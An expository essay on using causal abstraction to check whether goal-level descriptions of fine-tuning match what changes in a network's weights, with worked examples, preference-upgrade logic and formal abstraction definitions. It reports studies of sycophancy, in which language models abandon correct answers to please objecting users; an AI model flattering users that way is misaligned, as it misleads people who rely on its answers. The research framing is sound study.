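# Causal Abstraction as a Bridge Between Goal Models and Network Weights

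## The question and the basic concepts

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it to check whether a network reaches its answers the way a short, readable algorithm would. Developers often describe training in terms of goals ("the assistant should care more about honesty"), but training itself only adjusts numerical weights. Causal abstraction may also help here, because it offers a precise way to ask whether such a description is true of the weights.

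Suppose an assistant abandons correct answers whenever a user objects. Its developer trains it further on examples chosen to make it rank honesty above flattery, and afterwards it gives in less often. Is "honesty now ranks higher" a true description of what changed?

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on pairs of replies to favour the one that kept a correct answer under pressure. Before training, the model often dropped a correct answer on EX-FEVER, a set of fact-checking questions, when a user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason. Training cut that rate by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which the model corrected a wrong answer after reading a passage that supported the right one fell even further, by 53.7 points when the passage came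 as a reference note and by 48.9 when the user presented it as a personal claim.

An assistant that simply cared more about truth should not have become so much worse at accepting it. But on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same recipe cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised correct updating by about ten points. A developer who looked only at PopQA would have thought the results confirmed that the assistant cared more about truth.

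### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* (or parameters) are the stored numbers it uses on every run. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which it recomputes for each input. Each weight fixes how some earlier activation affects a later one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs.

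*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. One of its neurons has weights 1 and −1 on the inputs x₁ and x₂, so it outputs x₁ − x₂, or zero if that difference is negative. A second neuron does the same with x₂ − x₁. On the input (1, 0) the two activations are 1 and 0, and on (1, 1) both are 0. The activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair detects equality.

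Training changes the weights. The developer picks a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight went up. A *gradient step* moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

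Suppose the developer wants the first neuron to output 2 instead of 1 on the input (1, 0), perhaps because a stronger signal for unequal inputs would be useful. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, whose input was 0. A step with η = 0.1 raises the first weight from 1 to 1.1. The neuron now outputs 1.1 on (1, 0), slightly closer to the target, but it also outputs 0.1 instead of 0 on (1, 1), an input that wasn't used in the step. The partner neuron still outputs 0 on (1, 1), so the two activations now match only when both inputs are 0, and the pair no longer detects equality.

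*Fine-tuning* applies many such steps to a network that has already gone through its main training. A single step can change all of a large model's billions of weights. A *training update* is any rule that turns one set of weights into another, whether it is a single step or a whole fine-tuning run.

### Causal models and preferences

A *causal model* consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is the equation that computes its value from the variables it depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

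- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 (high), the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, Flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its own equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it sets Flame to 1 regardless of the knob and igniter. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it.

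A neural network is a causal model in which the neurons are the variables and the weights fix the mechanisms. A *goal model* is a small causal model in which goals, values or preferences determine choices.

The standard way to write down preferences is a *preference ordering*, which ranks alternatives by which is at least as good as which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes two properties that most applications assume. Completeness means that the ordering covers every pair of alternatives, and transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A *utility function* assigns a number to each alternative so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ranks above B. If only the ranking matters, the sizes of the numbers mean nothing beyond their order, so cubing them all would represent the same preferences.

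For the assistant, let each possible reply score 1 or 0 for truth and 1 or 0 for approval, meaning that it pleases the user. An assistant that ranks flattery first has the utility function

u = truth + 2 × approval

and the intended change turns this into

u = 2 × truth + approval.

When a user objects to a correct answer, the assistant can repeat the true answer or give the false one the user wants. The old function scores the true reply 1 and the false reply 2, so the assistant gives in. The new function reverses the scores, so the assistant keeps its answer. When the assistant was wrong and somebody shows it a passage with the right answer, and both replies would please the user equally, correcting the mistake scores higher under both functions. Swapping the two goals should therefore not reduce correct updating, and the loss on EX-FEVER must have another cause.

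One could still defend the developer's description by supposing that the assistant does rank truth first but has become worse at recognising it. Training would then have improved the ranking but also changed what the assistant concludes from a passage. This is possible, since Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) behind yielding overlap substantially with those behind correct updating, so a change aimed at one could easily disturb the other. But in that case training also changed a second mechanism, which the developer never mentioned, and "honesty now ranks higher" is at best part of the explanation.

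Even the fall in yielding has more than one possible explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two quantities that a count of changed answers combines. The lead is how strongly the model favors its own answer over the suggested one before the user says anything, measured in log-odds. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With a lead of 2 and a push of 3, the answer flips. If fine-tuning raises the lead to 4 and leaves the push at 3, the flips stop, even though the user's opinion affects the model as much as before. This possibility matters because the measurements showed that post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) does make models firmer in their answers.

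### Setting a variable and changing a mechanism

There are two ways to make the flattering assistant give an honest reply. An experimenter could set approval to 0 for every reply in a single run. The old utility function would then score the truthful reply 1 and the false one 0, so the assistant would keep its answer, but approval would count double again on the next run. Or the developer could swap the numbers in the utility function, which would change the assistant's behavior from then on. Someone who examines only one reply cannot tell which change was made.

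The same distinction applies to the grill. Kerosene sets the flame to low, whereas a regulator changes the equation for Flame by capping it at low. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out rare in both cases. If the igniter isn't pressed, the kerosene still burns, but the regulated grill stays cold.

Setting a variable in a network means overwriting activations. A Stanford AI Lab introduction to causal abstraction gives the example of a network that adds three numbers and may store the sum of the first two in one particular neuron. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9. The experimenter runs it on those numbers again, but replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on 4, 5 and 6. If the neuron holds the partial sum, this replaces 4 with 9 and the output becomes 14. The overwrite affects only that run, so 1, 3 and 5 give 9 again afterwards. A gradient step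 changes the mechanisms themselves, as it did for the equality detector, so it affects every later run.

Work on the causal modelling of agents makes this distinction formally. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), for instance, lists fixing an ordinary variable and fixing a mechanism as separate kinds of intervention. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain the difference with a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and on one try in four the mouse slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If somebody moves the cheese to the left for a single episode, the mouse can't know this and still goes right. If the cheese is on the left in nine episodes out of ten from now on, and the mouse has time to learn, it starts going left. Kenton and colleagues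 point out that a trained network's weights are usually frozen after training, so unlike the mouse, it adapts to a lasting change only if somebody retrains it.

The same distinction applies to remedies for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *MONICA* (2025) divides them into fine-tuning methods, which update a model's parameters, and methods that don't use fine-tuning, such as prompting and steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations). Steering can look permanent if it is applied on every run, but it does not change the weights.

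Causal abstraction was developed around interventions that set variables to chosen values. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a broader kind of intervention, an "interventional", as a rule that turns old mechanisms into new ones. The class includes every function from causal models to causal models over the same variables, so it includes gradient steps. But to relate a detailed model to a simple one, they consider only families of interventions that combine the way ordinary settings do: settings of different variables give the same result in either order, and a second setting of the same variable overrides the first. Gradient steps generally have neither property. For example, repeating the step on the neuron above takes its weight from 1.1 to 1.19, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice changes nothing the second time. A theory that works for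 swapped activations therefore cannot be applied to fine-tuning without changes.

### Two routes to a new goal model

The developer's question can now take a more exact form. From the old weights, two routes lead to a new goal model:

```
old weights    ---- train ---->    new weights
     |                                  |
  read off                           read off
     |                                  |
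     v                                  v
old goal model --- upgrade --->   new goal model
```

On the top route, the developer trains the network and then reads off the goal model that the new weights implement. On the bottom route, the developer reads off the old goal model and then changes it on paper, here by swapping the ranks of honesty and flattery. Such a change is called a *preference upgrade*. The description "honesty now ranks higher" is right if both routes lead to the same goal model, a condition mathematicians call *commutation*.

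Causal abstraction already uses a square of this shape for interventions. In the formulation of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), intervening on the network and then abstracting should give the same result as abstracting first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simple model. The question about goals replaces the intervention with a training update.

The equality detector fails the test. Its developer wanted to strengthen the signal for unequal inputs without changing what the pair detects, so the bottom route ends with a detector that still registers a match on (1, 1), while the top route ends with one that does not. The developer could not have discovered this from the training example, which the step handled as intended.

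If the routes reliably agreed, the developer could reason mostly with the goal model. The developer could use it to predict how the assistant would handle evidence before anyone had tested it on evidence, or whether a later instruction to be kind would undo an earlier one to be honest, without training the network to find out. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a similar hope behind existing work on interventions, that knowing a network's high-level computations would let people translate changes to high-level variables into changes to neurons. For training, they would translate an intended change of goals into a change of weights. Without reliable agreement, describing the assistant's goals is still a useful shorthand for test results, but the developer has to test each new kind of situation separately.

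All of this assumes that the developer can read off the goal model, but a plausible goal model may be wrong before any fine-tuning starts. Yao and colleagues studied 13 saved versions of models from five families and found that sycophancy is two behaviours with different origins. Every base model, meaning the network before post-training, already deferred to claims placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. A goal model with a single "flattery" variable would combine these behaviours, so a developer who demoted that variable would expect both to change, when training might change only one.

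The right-hand side of the square is also difficult because researchers usually fit the reading to one fixed network. For example, the procedure in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model does addition, searches for the part of the activations that carries a variable while the network stays frozen. Fine-tuning may move the variable. If the old reading then gives a strange result, the developer has to work out whether the assistant's goals have changed or only the place where the network stores them.

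## How a change of preference is modelled

The bottom route of the square needs an exact rule that turns any goal model into a new one. "Honesty should rank higher" is too vague, because many different new orderings would satisfy it. Logicians have defined several exact rules for changing an ordering, and reinforcement learning provides another that works with numbers.

### Worlds and links

Most of this work builds on the model in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2007). The model contains a set of *worlds*, which are complete ways things could turn out, and a relation ≤ between them, where "s ≤ t" means that t is at least as good as s. The relation must be reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive, but it need not be complete.

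We can picture s ≤ t as a link from s to t. *For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem, 2008) distinguishes four cases for a pair of worlds. If a link runs in just one direction, one world is strictly better, which gives two cases. If links run in both directions, the agent is indifferent. If there is no link, the agent has no way of comparing the worlds, so they are incomparable rather than equally good.

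### Suggestions, commands and lexicographic upgrades

Van Benthem and Liu imagine someone who is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" They model the friend's remark as a *suggestion*, written ♯φ, where φ is any statement. A suggestion deletes every link from a world where φ is true to a world where φ is false. Here it deletes the link from the trip to home, so staying at home no longer counts as at least as good as going. The link from home to the trip remains, so the person now strictly prefers the trip.

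If the person couldn't compare the two worlds to begin with, there is no link to delete, so the suggestion does nothing. A *command* instead adds a link from every world where φ is false to every world where φ is true. Here it adds a link from home to the trip, so the person now prefers the trip.

A command is not simply a stronger suggestion, though. Someone who was indifferent already had the link that the command adds, so they stay indifferent. A *lexicographic upgrade*, written ⇑φ, does both jobs. It puts every φ-world above every other world and keeps the old order within each group. The definitions give these results for "take a trip":

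| Before | After a suggestion | After a command | After a lexicographic upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Trip preferred | Indifferent | Trip preferred |
| Incomparable | Incomparable | Trip preferred | Trip preferred |
| Home preferred | Incomparable | Indifferent | Trip preferred |
| Trip preferred | Trip preferred | Trip preferred | Trip preferred |

Another defect of commands is that they can break transitivity. Suppose someone likes Rome better than Paris, and home better than either. The command to travel adds a link from home to Paris. Home is still at least as good as Rome, and Paris is now at least as good as home, but Paris is not at least as good as Rome. Suggestions never break transitivity. To do so, a suggestion would have to delete s→u while keeping s→t and t→u. It deletes s→u only if φ is true at s and false at u. But then it also deletes t→u if φ is true at t, or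 s→t if φ is false at t.

The developer of the assistant from the previous section needs the lexicographic upgrade ⇑truth. With u = truth + 2 × approval, the assistant ranks its four kinds of reply, from worst to best, as false and unwelcome, true and unwelcome, false and pleasing, and true and pleasing. The developer needs to swap only the middle two. Suggesting truth would make them incomparable, and commanding truth would make them tie. The lexicographic upgrade swaps them and changes nothing else, which gives the same order as u = 2 × truth + approval.

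A list of priorities can also describe the same change. The old assistant compares replies on approval first and uses truth to break ties. Van Benthem reports a theorem by Fenrong Liu that putting φ at the head of such a list and then deriving the order of worlds gives the same result as deriving the order first and then applying ⇑φ. This is a commuting square within preference logic, in which the priority list takes the place of the developer's network.

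Developers, however, usually talk about preferences between properties, such as honesty over flattery, and an order of worlds doesn't determine what such a preference means. On one reading that van Benthem discusses, an agent prefers truth to falsehood if for every false reply there is a true one at least as good. The flattering assistant meets this condition because it ranks a true and pleasing reply above every other kind. On a stricter reading, every true reply must be at least as good as every false one, and only the upgraded assistant meets that condition.

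Chang (2026) argues in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* that the way people compare options can change while their ranking of outcomes stays the same. In a well-known experiment, one programme saves 200 of 600 patients for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description counts survivors and the gamble when it counts deaths, although in both cases they rank 600 survivors above 200 and 200 above none. Chang explains the switch by proposing that they compare the programmes' worst outcomes when survivors are counted and their best outcomes when deaths are counted, and proves that no reordering of worlds can reproduce such switches in general. A developer who modelled every change in an assistant's choices as a new ordering could therefore misdescribe some of them.

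### Working out what an upgrade will do

A *reduction axiom* is a logical equivalence between a claim about what holds after an upgrade and a claim about what held before it. A developer can use it to answer questions about the new goal model by examining only the old one.

The axioms use two pieces of notation. ⟨pref⟩ψ is true at a world if ψ is true at some world at least as good as it. ⟨♯φ⟩ψ means that ψ is true after the suggestion φ. The main axiom for suggestions in van Benthem and Liu's paper is

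⟨♯φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯φ⟩ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨♯φ⟩ψ)

where ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ↔ is "exactly when".

The left side means that, after the suggestion, ψ is true in some world at least as good as the current one. This requires a link from the current world to such a world that survives the suggestion. A suggestion deletes a link only if φ is true where the link starts and false where it ends, so a link survives if φ is false at its start or true at its end. These are the two alternatives on the right side. Both contain ⟨♯φ⟩ψ rather than ψ because ψ may itself be about preferences that the suggestion has changed.

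In the trip example, let ψ be "I stay at home" and take the world where the person travels. Before the suggestion, ⟨pref⟩ψ was true there because staying at home was just as good. After the suggestion, the left alternative fails because the person is travelling in this world, and the right one fails because it requires a world where they both travel and stay at home. So ⟨pref⟩ψ is now false, which means that no world where they stay at home is at least as good as the trip.

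Other axioms cover the rest of the language. For plain facts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference dynamics* states that "p holds after an upgrade iff p held before the upgrade." Applying the axioms repeatedly moves the upgrade symbol deeper into a formula until it disappears. Van Benthem and Liu use this to prove that their system is complete, meaning that every statement true in all preference models can be proved in it.

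They also give a recipe for other upgrades. If one can define the new links by testing worlds, following old links one after another and combining the results, without unlimited repetition, the reduction axiom follows mechanically. For the lexicographic upgrade it is

⟨⇑φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(¬φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ E(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ))

Here E means "at some world, linked or not". The first two alternatives cover the old links within each group, and the last covers the new links from every ¬φ-world to every φ-world. All these axioms describe changes to an ordering and do not depend on how an agent learns. However, a later section covers reduction axioms for one neural learning rule.

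### Upgrades with numbers

Van Benthem and Liu end by noting that many applications require a measure of how strongly an agent prefers something, and they propose upgrades that add or subtract "points". Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding some outputs more than others, uses a rule of this kind.

Let the *policy* π be the probability that the assistant gives to each possible reply, and let r be the reward for each reply. A common way of fine-tuning language models looks for the new policy π′ that maximises

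expected reward − β × KL(π′, π)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one and is zero if they are the same. The number β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the reply with the highest reward. With it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the ideal solution is

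π′ ∝ π · exp(r/β)

so each reply's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered.

Suppose there are two replies with π = (0.5, 0.5), the rewards are (1, 0), and β = 1. Multiplying the first probability by e ≈ 2.72 and rescaling gives π′ = (0.73, 0.27). This policy scores about 0.62 on the objective, compared with 0.5 for leaving π unchanged and 0.31 for always giving the first reply. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) briefly proves that the solution is unique. The objective equals a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence from π′, so every other policy scores lower.

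Applying the same update again, with (0.73, 0.27) as the old policy, gives (0.88, 0.12). Each application adds r/β to the logarithm of a reply's probability before rescaling, so the rewards accumulate. Repeating a lexicographic upgrade, by contrast, has no effect. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives more generally that a series of updates equals one update with the sum of the rewards, provided that each stage measures its penalty from the previous stage's policy. If every stage measures its penalty from the original policy instead, the ideal result of the last stage depends only on that policy and the last reward.

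Exponential updates add points, so their order doesn't affect the result, but the order of lexicographic upgrades does. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023), which studies lexicographic upgrades on beliefs, describes how the most recent formula has the most influence on the ordering. Suppose an assistant starts out indifferent between a true but unwelcome reply and a false but pleasing one. If its developer upgrades truth and then approval, it ends up preferring the pleasing reply, and if the order is reversed, it prefers the true one. With exponential updates that reward truth with 2 points and approval with 1, the true reply gets 2 points and the pleasing one gets 1 in either order. So later training in kindness will always override earlier training in honesty if training works like a lexicographic upgrade, but only when the reward for kindness is larger if it works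 like an exponential update.

Two assistants, A and B, with policies (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9), both favour the second reply. If both receive the reward (1, 0) with β = 1, A's policy moves to about (0.64, 0.36), so it now favours the first reply, while B's moves only to about (0.23, 0.77), so it still favours the second. A goal model that records only how each assistant ranks the replies can't predict this difference, so for such updates it also has to record how strong the preferences are.

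Training may not reach the ideal policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very small models that choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one. Training with a weak penalty made 99.6% of outputs valid, but the resulting policies were on average 0.70 away from the intended distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the same kind of model could get within 0.36. The way the penalty is coded can also cause problems. Of the four implementations in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), three gave biased gradients, and two of those made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The exponential formula is therefore a candidate for the upgrade rule U, but a particular training run may not follow it.

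### Preferences inside a causal model

Causal abstraction compares causal models, so the developer has to turn the preference model into one. For the assistant, the variables can be the available replies, their features, their values and the choice:

- Truth and Approval = 1 or 0 for each reply
- Value = a × Truth + b × Approval
- Choice = the reply with the highest Value

The upgrade changes the mechanism for Value by replacing (a, b) = (1, 2) with (2, 1). For exponential updates, Choice would pick each reply with a probability proportional to exp(Value), and the upgrade would add r/β to Value. *Subjective Causality* (2024) connects preferences and causal models more generally by representing an agent's ranking of actions with a causal model, probabilities for what the agent doesn't know, and a utility function over the results.

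This scheme can't represent incomparable replies, because any two numbers can be compared. To include them, the mechanism would have to store the whole relation ≤, and Choice would pick some reply that no other reply strictly beats.

Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable its own *mechanism variable*, whose value determines how the ordinary variable depends on the others. In their example of a mouse on ice, the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, its chance of slipping and the probability that the cheese is on the right. For the assistant, the mechanism variable for Value holds the pair (1, 2), and a preference upgrade sets it to (2, 1).

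Mechanism variables can influence one another, and Kenton and colleagues use this to work out what an agent wants for its own sake. The mouse adapts its decision rule when the ice becomes more slippery. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. One could test in the same way whether an assistant values truth or only the approval that truth brings. This would involve making approval independent of truth, changing which replies are true, retraining the assistant, and checking whether its decision rule still follows the truth.

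Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A network with frozen weights generally wouldn't adapt, so it usually isn't an agent by this definition, though the network together with its training process is. Their test therefore identifies the goals of the training process, but the developer wants to know the finished network's goals.

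A more basic objection is that the method starts with convenient variables already given. The online essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that researchers have only the low-level computation, so it is unclear which weights they should edit, or how, to see what happens when "truth" changes. The essay uses total cholesterol as an example. Two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease, because one raises LDL and the other HDL, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect. The same could be true of "flattery" if it covers both of the behaviours that Yao and colleagues distinguished.

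In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a procedure for measuring and setting each variable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adds that someone has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. It is also not enough to find a utility function that fits the assistant's choices. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that a constant utility function makes every choice equally good, so it fits any behaviour and predicts nothing.

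Jørgensen and colleagues also show how one might justify a high-level model instead of assuming it. Their example is an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor maximises the prediction and the critic minimises its own error, so neither directly maximises the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could still model the pair as a single agent pursuing reward, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues argue for it by treating the single agent as a causal abstraction of the two components.

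## Causal abstraction: when a high-level model fits a network

Researchers have defined "causal abstraction" in several ways, and whether an actor and a critic can count as one agent depends on the definition. All the definitions compare a detailed *low-level* model with a simpler *high-level* one. For the assistant, these are the network and the goal model. The definitions all require that matching interventions have matching effects, but they differ in what counts as matching. The later ones are mostly stricter, because the first accepted some pairs of unrelated models.

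### Why "set total cholesterol to 200" has no single effect

The cholesterol example from the previous section comes from a real dispute. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as the variable, since LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it.

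Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's risk score is LDL − HDL. Someone with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 170 and a score of 70. One diet brings the total to 200 by raising LDL to 150, which gives a score of 100. Another brings it to 200 by raising HDL to 80, which gives a score of 40. A high-level model that contains only Total and Risk must predict a single score for a total of 200, so it will be wrong about at least one of the diets.

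Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define the *abstract invariance condition*, which requires low-level states with the same high-level value to have the same high-level effects. The set of all low-level states that share a high-level value is called a *fibre*. In one of their examples, a study of diet and body mass replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories (4, 9 and 4 per gram). Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both come to 36 calories, so they lie in the same fibre. The replacement is legitimate only if swapping one for the other makes no difference to body mass.

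The cholesterol model can be fixed either by keeping LDL and HDL as separate variables or by restricting the interventions. If everyone's HDL is 50 and the allowed diets change only LDL, then Risk = Total − 100 holds exactly, whereas if HDL always makes up a quarter of the total, the exact equation is Risk = Total ÷ 2. The two equations agree at a total of 200, but at 240 the first gives a risk of 140 and the second 120. The effect of total cholesterol therefore depends on which interventions the modeller allows, and neither equation can be trusted for diets other than those it assumes.

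"Set Approval to 1" may be a similar shorthand in a network. Many activation patterns could count as Approval = 1, and the goal model is correct for all of them only if they all lead to the same choice.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first of the definitions, *exact transformation*. It uses two functions. The *state map* τ takes the values of all the low-level variables and returns the values of the high-level ones. The *intervention map* ω takes each allowed low-level intervention and returns a high-level one. In the notation that Geiger and colleagues later adopted for neural networks, the condition is

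τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)) for every allowed intervention I

L_I is the low-level model after the intervention I, and Solve returns the values that satisfy all of a model's equations. For an ordinary network, solving the equations means running it. On the left side, an experimenter overwrites some activations, runs the network and reads off the high-level values. On the right side, the experimenter translates the intervention into the goal model's terms and solves that model. Rubenstein and colleagues' own version compares probability distributions because their models include random noise.

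They place two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the high-level model would describe actions that nobody could carry out. ω must also preserve order, so that if one low-level intervention extends another, the same holds for their high-level counterparts.

The second requirement, on order, excludes some strange pairings. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, two causes always cancel when nobody intervenes, so their sum is 0. The high-level model replaces the causes with their sum but lets it vary at random. Without the order requirement, one could match "do nothing" at the low level with "set the sum to 0" at the high level, and "set the second cause to 0" with "do nothing". All the probabilities would agree, but the high-level model would describe an untouched system as one that somebody had intervened on.

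If the condition holds, the high-level model alone is enough to predict the effect of a high-level intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the condition can hold for some averages. In a linear model with many causes and many effects, one can replace the causes with their average and the effects with theirs if each cause has the same total influence on the effects and interventions set all the causes or all the effects together. LDL and HDL have opposite influences, so this result doesn't cover them.

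### τ-abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and only one set of background conditions ever occurs, each model has just one outcome. A τ that sends every state of the first model to the outcome of the second then satisfies the condition, even if one model describes the weather and the other an election. Comparing a goal model with a network on a single prompt, without intervening, is an equally weak test. Beckers and Halpern therefore first require the condition to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions.

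That change doesn't rule out other bad cases. In one, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are independent in the second. The allowed interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω matches these interventions with each other, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. This problem arises because ω can be chosen freely, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ.

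A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves others open. Their rule finds the intervention's high-level counterpart by applying τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which some variables Y have the values y, the intervention corresponds to "set Y to y". Otherwise, it has no counterpart. For example, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 corresponds to setting the total to 200. Setting only LDL to 150 is compatible with any total from 150 upwards, so it has no high-level counterpart.

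Beckers and Halpern also require τ to map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. Otherwise, one could add to the high-level model a switch that is always on in practice, and choose arbitrary equations for when it is off. A goal model could then include a "malicious mode" that no state of the network represents, and still pass the test for abstraction. With both changes, and a matching requirement for background conditions, the relation is called a *τ-abstraction*.

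This definition lets the modeller choose which interventions to allow. A *strong* τ-abstraction removes most of that freedom by allowing every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart and requiring those counterparts to include every possible high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern show how demanding this is with an object whose velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. An object of any mass can have any combination of the two energies, so by their rule setting the mass corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the high-level model is not a strong abstraction. It is a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions always set velocity, height and mass together.

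### Constructive abstraction

Mass is a problem partly because it contributes to both energies. In a *constructive abstraction*, which Beckers and Halpern define as a special case of strong abstraction, no low-level variable can contribute to two high-level variables. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and a separate function computes its value from that group alone. τ ignores any low-level variables left over. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes, these functions completely determine τ.

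Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. They also conjectured that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. If so, a search for strong abstractions would need to consider only separate groups of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic kind, and particularly suited to AI models.

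In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth doubted the conjecture and proposed a counterexample. Its low-level model shuffles a set of variables at random before computing something from each, while its high-level model keeps them in their original order. τ needs the shuffled order to find any one of the results, so every high-level variable depends on the same low-level variable, which can belong to only one group. Wentworth could not rule out that some other τ would work. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) later gave further examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. A network could pose the same problem if it stored "the user's opinion" in different neurons depending on the prompt, because no fixed group of neurons would hold that variable.

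### The version for neural networks

Geiger and colleagues adapt these definitions to networks. They call the choice of groups and functions an *alignment*. It has three parts:

- a group of low-level variables for each high-level variable
- a function for each group that reads off the high-level value
- a remainder, possibly empty, that belongs to no high-level variable

An alignment determines both τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment if this pair satisfies the exact transformation condition.

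We can check this by hand for the equality detector from the first section, with its original weights. The inputs are 0 or 1, and we add an output neuron that sums the two activations. The high-level model has a variable Equal, which is true when the inputs match, and a variable Answer, which is "same" if Equal is true and "different" otherwise. The alignment maps the pair of neurons to Equal and the output neuron to Answer. Activations of (0, 0) mean Equal is true, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) mean it is false. An output of 0 means "same", and anything higher means "different".

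On the input (1, 1), both activations are 0 and the answer is "same". If an experimenter overwrites the activations with (1, 0), the output becomes 1, which means "different". Setting Equal to false in the high-level model also gives "different". For each of the four inputs, the experimenter can leave the activations alone or overwrite them with one of the three patterns, and the two models agree in all 16 cases.

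The pattern (1, 1) is missing from this list because no input produces it. If the alignment mapped any two matching activations to "equal", it would map (1, 1) to true, but the output would be 2, which means "different". Geiger and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the functions be undefined for some patterns. This makes the condition easier to satisfy than Beckers and Halpern's version, which requires a value for every pattern, but the high-level model then makes no predictions about the excluded patterns.

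The condition also distinguishes a variable that the network uses from one that it only contains. Suppose a third neuron detected equality on its own and the output depended only on that neuron. The original pair would still match Equal on every input, but overwriting it would no longer change the answer, so the alignment would fail. Putting the third neuron in the remainder wouldn't help, because the remainder keeps running during an intervention. But a neuron that only passes the pair's result on to the output can go there.

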